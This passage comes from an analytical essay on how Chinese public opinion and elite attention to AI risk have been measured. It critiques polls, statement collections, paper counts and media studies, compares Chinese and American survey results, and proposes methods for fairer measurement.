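The Paper, a state-backed news outlet in Shanghai, ran another poll in early March 2024, in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to a loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. Concordia AI points out that The Paper did not explain what it meant by "loss of control" or ask people to weigh the danger against the benefits. Some respondents could have agreed while thinking of deepfake fraud that the police can't stop, rather than superintelligence.

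The Chinese polls asked different questions and each recruited its own kind of volunteer, so differences between them can't show a trend. For example, the difference between 63% in March 2024 and 17% in April does not reflect a collapse in fear of AI. The Paper asked a broad audience whether something might go wrong, while Corvino and Li asked students about a threat to the human race. Concordia AI concluded in May 2024 that no Chinese poll on AI had a fully representative sample and that those on frontier AI were "not at all representative". It cautiously interpreted the polls as showing that the public thinks AI could cause extinction but that people can control the risk.

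### A survey that repeated its questions

The best evidence of change in Chinese public opinion comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, which asked the same questions in July 2019 and July 2023. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares the answers of 4,000 people in 2019 with those of 5,000 in 2023. The academy chose 20 cities of different sizes and used quotas to match respondents to each city's population. Its sample is much better than any other survey's, though it covers only urban adults who use the internet.

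Yang and Zhang report that average agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose over the four years by nearly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while optimism about AI fell. The pattern was the same for younger and older people, and for those with and without degrees. Yang and Zhang have no figures from the years in between, so they can't tell whether the change came before or after ChatGPT's release. Americans also became more uneasy about AI between Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, so opinion in the two countries seems to have moved in the same direction, although from very different starting points.

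The harms people had in mind were probably mundane. When the academy asked in 2023 which recent AI stories people had followed, 49% chose criminals using AI for telephone and online fraud, the most common answer. That May, police publicised one such case, in which a businessman in Fuzhou lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. The extinction statement appeared the same month, but Yang and Zhang do not mention extinction. They say people's anxiety about technology centres on job losses.

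### Questions asked in both countries

The World Risk Poll, an international survey, asked people in both countries in 2019 whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next twenty years. Chinese respondents were among the most hopeful in the world, while many North Americans expected harm, so the gap predates ChatGPT and the extinction statement. Dreksler and colleagues cite the poll among surveys that found substantial differences between cultures.

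The polling company Ipsos has asked most often whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In its survey published in January 2022, which Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said they did. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the Chinese figure at about 87% by 2025. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026 and found little further change.

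| Share who agreed | China, 2024 | China, 2026 | United States, 2024 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 85% | 39% | 38% |
| AI products make me excited | 80% | 83% | 34% | 33% |
| AI products make me nervous | 34% | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| AI is likely to replace my current job within five years | 43% | 52% | 24% | 25% |

The 47-point gap on benefits in 2026 is partly the result of American pessimism. China was 30 points above the 32-country average of 55% and the United States was 17 points below it, so an explanation that covers only China will leave out more than a third of the gap.

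The results in the last two rows are less familiar than those in the first. Chinese respondents became somewhat more nervous over the two years, but no less enthusiastic. About half now expect AI to take their job, twice the American share. When they say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, they don't mean that it poses no threat to them.

Answers to another Ipsos question, which comes closer to loss of control, suggest that the Chinese public does have concerns about AI. Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether they expected a "rogue AI program" to cause problems around the world in 2023. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that 27% did on average, but that the share was significantly higher in China, India and Indonesia. Ipsos (2024) put the average at 35% in its predictions for 2025, unchanged from the year before.

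Surprisingly, people in the countries most excited about AI are also the most likely to expect it to go rogue. This may be because people who expect AI to be powerful expect it to do both more good and more harm. A program that causes "problems" is also much less serious than extinction, so someone could expect one and still have faith in the technology.

### How far to trust the gap

Answers to a general question about AI's benefits are a poor guide to what people think about superintelligence. Respondents probably think of the AI products they use, such as translation apps and chatbots, and someone can like these and still fear a system that nobody can control. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% of people worldwide were confident in "narrow" AI, which does a single task such as filtering spam, but that confidence fell when they heard the words "artificial general intelligence"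 or "super intelligence". Zeng and Sun's respondents also saw both great benefits and an existential risk.

Small changes of wording affect the Chinese figure. A 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published in 2025, asked about the "risks" of AI, where Ipsos asks about "drawbacks". The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that 69% of the survey's Chinese respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks, about 18 points fewer than in the Ipsos survey of the same year. The samples also differed, but "risk" may well bring more serious dangers to mind than "drawback".

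Some Chinese respondents also seem inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, 79% said they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 52% said they trusted AI tools and so didn't check their work. At least 31% must have agreed with both statements, though the two are hard to reconcile. In the United States the figures were 49% and 23%, so it is possible that no one there agreed with both. A habit of agreeing would inflate the 85% of Chinese respondents who said AI had more benefits than drawbacks. But it can't explain the whole gap between the two countries, because 58% of Chinese respondents disagreed with the statement that AI made them nervous.

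The samples probably also exaggerate Chinese optimism. Ipsos found that 90% of Chinese respondents with jobs said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 49% of Americans. The Chinese figure is hard to believe for a workforce with so many farmers, builders and factory workers, and suggests that Ipsos reached mainly office workers in cities. People with higher incomes were also the most positive about AI and the least nervous, so a sample with too few poor people would overstate a country's optimism.

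Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about the Melbourne survey, because online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people. The survey's researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. These controls help, but they can't recover the opinions of villagers the survey never reached, who may think differently from city residents of the same age and education.

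Translation adds some uncertainty. Corvino and Li found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, so they used "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) instead. They tried to word each question so that people would answer it the same way in either language. Zeng and Sun's "strong AI" covers everything from a human-level machine to one far beyond people, so their 68% figure might have been different if they had asked about human-level and far more capable AI separately.

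Better samples and wording would probably shrink the gap between the two countries but not eliminate it. The gap appears in surveys by several organisations over seven years, and it is far larger than the errors pollsters usually find. For example, Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew study in which 4% to 7% of respondents in online opt-in polls gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. The evidence on extinction is much weaker, since it rests mainly on one survey of students and other Chinese polls suggest the opposite.

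### Why Chinese respondents are optimistic

The most obvious explanation for Chinese optimism about AI is that many Chinese adults have watched new technology arrive together with rising incomes. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025, and shoppers went straight from cash to paying by phone. People who remember this have good reason to expect the next technology to improve their lives too. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with 24% of Americans. Ipsos also found that countries more excited about AI tend to be more hopeful about the economy.

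Survey results from other countries support this explanation. In the same survey, 80% of Indians and 77% of Indonesians saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, not far below the share in China. Corvino and Li also place Chinese students closer to respondents in developing countries than to those in Europe or America. India and Indonesia have very different political systems from China's, so whatever makes people there hopeful can't be unique to Communist Party rule.

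State messaging presumably contributes to this optimism. Chinese schools teach that the country suffered invasion and humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution, and officials have long told people to seize each new opportunity. A leading state newspaper warned in 2019 that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". But the government's influence over opinion has limits. According to Yang and Zhang, optimism fell between 2019 and 2023, while the government was heavily promoting AI. In January 2026, state media remade "New Boy", a much-loved 1999 song about the promise of Windows 98, as "New Bot", but the remake flopped.

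Some respondents may also have hidden their real views. Corvino and Li take this possibility seriously because students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, even though the published answers are anonymous. They are most doubtful about the answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government's position. But they note that Americans support regulation too.

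In comments on an online repost of *Survey*, one of the two researchers says that they did not ask any Chinese authority for approval, that nobody gave them trouble, and that none of the students they dealt with seemed worried about taking part. A worried student might not have shown it, but the survey answers are stronger evidence. Students named surveillance and loss of privacy as AI's most concerning risk, which is more politically sensitive to say in Beijing than that AI might one day threaten humanity, and by then Gao Wen had written about human extinction in a Party newspaper. Fear of the authorities is therefore unlikely to explain why only 17% saw such a threat, though it could have raised the figure for regulation.

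Another explanation is that much of the enthusiasm comes from fear. In a 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Qian traces this fear to the 1990s, when the government restructured state-owned industry. More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many of them lived in the industrial northeast, where employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools. Meanwhile, people on the southern coast were growing rich. Many of those left behind came to believe that only lazy or useless workers had been laid off, and people learned that the only safe response to upheaval was to join it early.

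Qian borrows the term "last bus" mentality from the anthropologist Xiang Biao to describe the feeling that each new opportunity is the final one. Learning English seemed like the last bus around 2000, as did learning to code in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite several government warnings about its security. Someone in that queue would very likely tell a pollster that AI is beneficial. Qian argues that the polls can't distinguish people who welcome AI from people who think it is unavoidable and are afraid of missing it.

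Several surveys fit this account. Yang and Zhang found that more people were anxious about failing to keep up with technology in 2023 than in 2019, especially those over 35 and those without degrees, who have the most reason to worry. In the 2026 Ipsos figures, Chinese respondents were very enthusiastic about AI, though many expected it to take their job. Ipsos suspects that fear of missing out leads people around the world to use tools they don't fully trust, and no country had a higher share of people who said they did this than China.

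The argument's weakness is that it can explain almost any result. If Chinese respondents had been gloomy about AI, the layoffs of the 1990s would have explained that equally well. It also isn't clear why the trauma of layoffs in the northeast should shape the answers of people who grew up in prosperous Shenzhen, or of students born after the layoffs ended. Qian argues that the mentality has since spread to every class and region. Pollsters could test the argument by comparing the northeast with the southern coast, or by asking people separately whether they want AI and whether they feel they have a choice about it.

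Qian is probably right that fear is part of the enthusiasm, but growth explains most of it better because it also accounts for the optimism of Indians and Indonesians, who did not live through China's layoffs. Neither explanation has much to do with superintelligence. People who fear being left behind by AI worry that others will use it better, which gives them a reason to speed up.

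## How elite attention in China has been studied

Pollsters have reached very few of the scientists who advise the Chinese government and, as far as anyone knows, none of its leaders. Most of what outsiders know about these advisers and leaders comes from a handful of researchers who collect their public statements and try to judge how significant those statements are.

### Collecting statements

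Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They began by searching for the Chinese term for AGI and found their other search terms in the results. They gave priority to officials, senior professors and others likely to advise policymakers. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the statements that had no English version.

Collecting Chinese warnings is a good way to show that concern exists. At a House hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence think tank, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". A few Chinese warnings are enough to refute him, and Wasil and Durgin had published a collection of them a year earlier.

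But no number of warnings collected this way can show how common the concern is. Imagine two countries with 200 senior AI scientists each:

| | Warn in public | Dismiss the risk in public | Say nothing | Statements a collector keeps | Possible share who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 12 | 8 | 180 | 12 | 6% to 96% |
| Country B | 12 | 100 | 88 | 12 | 6% to 50% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that everyone who speaks is sincere and that anyone who is silent might be worried. The collector would find 12 warnings in each country, even though open sceptics outnumber open worriers by about eight to one in Country B.

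Such a collection can also show a false trend. Suppose 50 scientists discussed the future of AI in 2020 and 10 warned of disaster, while 400 discussed it in 2024 and 40 warned of disaster. The collector would find four times as many warnings in 2024, even though the share of scientists who warned had halved.

Wasil and Durgin admit that their method was subjective and call their findings illustrative. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear existential risk as an "influential minority". This is probably right, but their collection can't show that these scholars are a minority, because they did not count anyone else.

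Wasil and Durgin quote four Chinese individuals by name, including Fang Binxing and Zeng Yi, all from a website of translations run by Concordia AI. So when they and Concordia AI both report that Chinese experts are worried, they are relying partly on the same texts.

### Counting papers

Concordia AI has surveyed the field repeatedly, which makes change easier to see. For its spring 2024 report, it counted only Chinese safety papers on frontier models, so that it could be confident about each item. This excluded many relevant papers on smaller models, which researchers often use to study interpretability, or what happens inside a model. The exclusion partly explains why Concordia AI found so little Chinese work on interpretability.

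To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, because those people had probably guided the work. A group qualified if one of its members had held that position on at least three papers. Concordia AI counted 11 groups in May 2024, down from 13 in October 2023, even though the monthly number of papers had more than doubled, because it had made its criteria much stricter. It dropped five groups, merged two into one and added four.

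Concordia AI has no comparable rule for choosing which experts' statements to report, so that part of its work has the same weakness as Wasil and Durgin's collection. Its paraphrases may also differ from what the speaker said. It writes that Premier Li Qiang, in Davos in January 2024, discussed red lines that AI must not cross "in order to avoid existential risks". If Li used those words, they are among the most important evidence about what the leadership thought before the Third Plenum. But Concordia AI was summarizing his answer and may have added the mention of existential risks itself.

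Concordia AI discloses that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that none of these payments were related to the report. The report is still fairly blunt about Chinese developers. Concordia AI found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek had described little action on frontier risks when they released new models. It also could not verify a claim by the financial technology company Ant Group that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics.

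Concordia AI's involvement in the field it describes is probably a bigger problem than the fees. It holds a post on the safety committee of an industry alliance whose work it assesses, organises forums, and advises on policy. But an organisation without these connections would know much less.

### Reading official texts

Sheehan interpreted the Third Plenum's sentence on AI oversight mainly by its position in the document, and also by its wording and later official commentary. Position only narrows down the kind of danger, because a sentence that follows food safety and biological hazards could refer to an AI-assisted epidemic, a power grid failure or a system that nobody can shut down.

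Sheehan partly made up for this by saying in advance what would count as better evidence. He suggested watching whether China gave more power to bodies that work on frontier safety or, as an even stronger sign, created an institution like the British and American safety institutes. CnAISDA appeared six months later, but it had no staff or budget, so it fell well short of what he had described.

A single document also can't show change, so it helps to compare it with an earlier one of the same type. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published in Concordia AI's newsletter, found that the plan for 2026 to 2030 covered AI safety and governance in more depth than the previous plan had. But comparing only the two plans can make some language seem newer than it is, because many of the new plan's phrases on AI development had appeared almost word for word in a government document the previous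 August.

### Following people and institutions

Karson Elmgren's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three scientists over several years: Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Following the same people lets Elmgren distinguish changes in their views from changes in who is speaking. For example, Huang has expected AGI in about 2045 since 2015, so he probably didn't become more cautious because he expected it sooner.

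The essay also shows how easily a single quotation can mislead, since a writer could accurately quote Huang as either a supporter or an opponent of a pause. He signed the pause letter in 2023, and in mid-2025 he credited it, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5. In the same interview he said the right response to AI's risks was to speed up defences, not to slow down development.

Elmgren compares what the scientists say with what their laboratories do. Zhou argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the 45-degree line this would make on a graph. His laboratory does a lot of safety research, unlike Huang's academy, so there is more reason to believe him. But Elmgren examined SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou seems to regard as safe by design, and found no obvious difference between how it was trained and how other developers train leading models.

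A study of three careers can't represent the profession. Elmgren chose these scientists partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, so the essay provides little evidence about colleagues who never mention it.

Singer and colleagues, including Elmgren, used a similar approach to study how CnAISDA came about. They conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They found that in June 2024 several Chinese panellists at the Beijing academy's conference welcomed the idea of a national safety institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In September, a slide in Zeng's speech at the United Nations mentioned a network with almost the same Chinese name as CnAISDA. Meanwhile, other groups set up institutes and websites of their own.

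CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, which supports their view that the university was at the centre of the project. They found it harder to explain why the members included an industrial research centre with little connection to AI. They suggest it might have been there to provide administrative support or to speak for economic development.

Interviews can uncover disagreements that never appear in print. But people who have built an institution have reason to exaggerate how much they mattered and how sincere they were. Researchers are also more likely to study existing institutions than rejected proposals, though the proposals might reveal more about the government's priorities.

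### Chinese coverage of Western essays

Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, took a different approach and examined what Chinese media wrote about four Western essays. All four predict superintelligence within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should keep its lead through a government project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.
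- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

Duff found 61 Chinese items, and about 52 of them (85%) took no position on the essay they discussed. He describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. His examples suggest it was serious, but an article that takes no position is not evidence of sympathy. A journalist can find a prediction of catastrophe interesting enough to summarise without believing it.

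*Superintelligence Strategy* attracted only six items and *Situational Awareness* attracted 13, while the other two essays attracted more than 20 each. Duff suggests that advanced AI was becoming a more prominent subject in China. That may be true, but the essays differ in much more than their dates. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out only a month before *AI 2027*, and Chinese editors might well have found military deterrence more sensitive and less entertaining than a story about the near future.

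Duff estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay each reached more than a million readers, mostly through technology and financial media. The only state-affiliated coverage he found came from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, and one state-backed think tank. This is good evidence that Chinese people who follow technology can easily come across the argument about superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about officials. Duff thinks commentators may influence officials, but he did not trace any idea from an article into a policy.

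Duff looked only for coverage of these essays, so he can't show how prominent they were in Chinese writing on AI. It would help to know how many articles the same outlets published on AI in total, and whether an optimistic Western essay would have received as much attention.

The people who produce these studies also know one another. Oliver Guest, who helped write the CnAISDA study, supervised Duff and gave him the idea for the project. Elmgren commented on Duff's work, and Sheehan commented on the CnAISDA study. This isn't improper in a small field, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

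### What speech reveals under censorship

Duff found that only 43% of the Chinese items mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was central to all four essays. The share was 60% among items about *AI 2027* and 18% among items about Amodei's essay, which calls the Communist Party a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" in its translation.

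The original essays were freely available in China and some outlets discussed the passages about China, so Duff thinks writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves. Some may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The cuts still give a rough idea of what Chinese editors considered risky, since they removed criticism of the Party but often kept the warnings about AI.

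Gao Wen was able to write about human extinction in a Party newspaper in 2023, so scientists who have said nothing since then about losing control of AI probably had some freedom to speak. Their silence is slight evidence that they don't consider the danger urgent, though they may just prefer to discuss their own research. If the Party had banned the subject, their silence would not be evidence of their views.

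Scientists in China may be allowed to describe a danger without being allowed to oppose government policy. A scientist who wants China to develop AGI carefully can say so without much risk, but one who wants China to stop developing it has more reason to keep quiet. Public statements may therefore understate support for stopping development.

After Xi Jinping endorsed the phrase about keeping AI under human control in October 2023, an official who repeated it revealed very little about his own views. Xue Lan's committee had used it two years earlier, before the top leaders did, so the committee's wording is better evidence of what its members thought.

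Chinese warnings could also be insincere, meant to persuade foreigners that China is cautious. Elmgren doubts this of the three scientists in the essay, who spoke mostly in Chinese. Elmgren adds that even if their remarks were a deception, they would mainly have influenced Chinese opinion, because the scientists are among the best-known voices on the subject in China. A government that wanted to race ahead without public worry would have little reason to arrange such a deception.

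This reply is weaker for statements written with foreigners, such as those of IDAIS, and for CnAISDA, whose website had no Chinese version. The signatories may be sincere, but their audience was partly foreign. Elmgren finds vanity more plausible than deception. Vanity is most likely in people who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it.

### The dispute over CSET's 2022 report

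A collection of quotations can just as easily give the opposite impression. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) investigated who in China was working towards general AI. They described about 30 organisations and quoted 11 experts to support the argument that China's research establishment welcomed it. Three of the 11 were Gao, Huang and Zeng, whose warnings appear in Wasil and Durgin's collection. These three men both wanted general AI and feared it, but a reader of either collection alone would see only one of these attitudes.

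Hannas and colleagues sometimes overstated what their quotations showed. They wrote that Zeng was "on record backing" general AI, but in the passage they quote, he says only that some general ability may make a system more robust in unexpected situations. They also listed AI safety research among the possible signs of progress towards advanced AI, whereas Concordia AI treats it as a sign of concern. It could be either, because a laboratory that expects to build a powerful system has a practical reason to study how to control it.

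The larger dispute is over what China meant by aiming for a "first mover advantage" (先发优势) in its 2017 AI plan. Hannas and colleagues took this to imply an ever-widening lead over other countries, because AI might eventually produce better versions of itself. If the plan's drafters had meant that, Chinese leaders would have accepted a central premise of the superintelligence argument five years before ChatGPT. But the self-improvement explanation is the researchers' own. Critics think the phrase more likely had an ordinary commercial meaning, that Chinese firms would enter new industries early and win a large share of the market. They also object that Hannas and colleagues treat ministries, companies and laboratories as if they were following one plan, and misdescribe the research at some laboratories.

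Translation is another source of disagreement. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, Hannas and Chang said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers used 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. They concluded that both countries had the same goal. This is hard to reconcile with their 2022 report, in which they rejected "AGI" as too ambiguous and wrote that the Chinese term referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might match, exceed or fall short of human intelligence.

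*China's Cognitive AI Research*, a later CSET study, examined papers published from 2018 to 2022. It found that most dealt with routine applications, but that a significant number concerned technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. The papers are good evidence that some scientists were working towards AGI, but not that the leadership had directed them to. Scientists in any country with a large AI industry would probably have published similar work.

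Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites state-funded computing centres and research programmes, and a claim by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. But a company head's prediction is weak evidence of what the Party thinks. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic replies that China's much-publicised AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

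The online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* was divided over whether 通用人工智能, a term in the 2026 five-year plan, meant AGI. One participant said the reference could matter more than earlier ones because five-year plans influence the promotion of provincial leaders. Another noted that the reference took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

Hannas and colleagues were right that many prominent Chinese scientists wanted to build general AI, and they noticed this before most American observers did. Their evidence that China had a unified national strategy to build it first was much weaker.

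### Counting words in a fixed set of texts

A researcher could avoid much of this selection by choosing the texts first and then counting how often a term appears. The People's Daily is an obvious choice because it has been published for decades and represents the Party's views. The South China Morning Post describes a program by the economists Weifeng Zhong and Julian Tszkin Chan that processed every article in the People's Daily's history and used its front pages to track changes in the government's priorities. *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics* (Zhu and Zhong, 2024) used articles on the People's Daily website to study official attention to AI.

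MacroPolo (2021), an American research group, counted references to five technologies in the People's Daily. AI appeared in 112 headlines in 2019 and 2020, more than any of the others. 5G had the second-highest number of headlines but the fewest references in the full text, so a technology's rank can depend on which of the two is counted.

None of these projects measured attention to loss of control or extinction, and no published study seems to have counted such terms in a fixed set of Chinese texts over time. Research on other countries shows that such a study is possible. Fast and Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), analysed 30 years of articles in The New York Times. They found more optimism than pessimism throughout, but growing fear of losing control of AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles into those about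 long-term risk, short-term risk and no risk. Most had no central argument about risk, which a search for warnings would not have shown.

The best model for this kind of research is probably *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports. It found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023. In 2025, 918 of 1,561 reports, or 59%, did not mention AI as a risk. Including these reports in the count made it possible to measure how common the concern was as well as how fast it had grown. General references to AI also rose, from 12% of reports in 2020 to 56% in 2025, so some of the increase in risk mentions may reflect companies writing more about AI.

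A count of Chinese texts would need carefully chosen search terms. Gao, Huang and their co-authors called AGI "strong AI" (强人工智能) in the Chinese title of their 2021 paper, so a title search for 通用人工智能 would miss it. If other writers have since switched from 强人工智能 to 通用人工智能, a count of titles using the latter would rise even if interest had not grown.

Translation mistakes can be just as damaging. The keyword list that Hannas and colleagues published as a first attempt translates "intelligence explosion" as 知识爆炸, which means "knowledge explosion". The list also includes "relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders that shares the initials RSI with "recursive self-improvement".

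### What a fair measure would need

Measuring elite attention requires a list of people, because counting words in newspapers would only show what editors printed. Researchers could list everyone who held certain positions in 2020, such as members of the science ministry's expert committee, computer scientists in the national academies and heads of the largest AI companies. They would then search for all of each person's public statements about AI in each year, and record whether the person warned of extreme risk, dismissed it, discussed AI without mentioning that risk or said nothing about AI.

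The people on the list would have to stay the same, at least for the main comparison. Otherwise, if a ministry replaced a sceptical adviser with a worried one, it would look as if someone had changed his mind. The researchers could follow new office-holders separately.

Researchers would also need to define clearly what counts as dismissing the risk. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents the views of Chinese scientists who doubt that large language models will lead to general AI. Some of them may think superintelligence is a fantasy, but others may expect a different method to produce it. Only the first group are sceptics about the risk, so a coder who counted both would overstate the number of sceptics.

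At least two fluent readers should classify each statement separately, without knowing who made it or when. Otherwise, a reader who expects concern to have grown might take an ambiguous use of *anquan* to mean "security" in 2020 and "safety" in 2024. Recording the audience as well would let researchers compare speeches to Party officials with speeches to foreigners.

Old Chinese web pages often disappear because censors remove them or the site closes. A search in 2026 will therefore find a larger share of statements from 2024 than from 2020, which makes concern seem to have grown faster than it did. Researchers can reduce this problem by using printed newspapers, journals and archived pages, and by saving new statements as they appear.

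A comparison with the United States would need the same rules for selecting statements in both countries. Wasil and Durgin took two of their seven American statements, those by Amodei and Bengio, from testimony at a Senate hearing on regulating AI. Their Chinese statements came from papers, essays, a technical standard and a diplomatic initiative. China has no close equivalent of a public congressional hearing, so Chinese experts get fewer chances to answer direct questions about the worst case.

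Following 200 people from 2020 to 2024 would produce 1,000 records, one per person per year, which a small team of Chinese speakers could probably classify in a few months.
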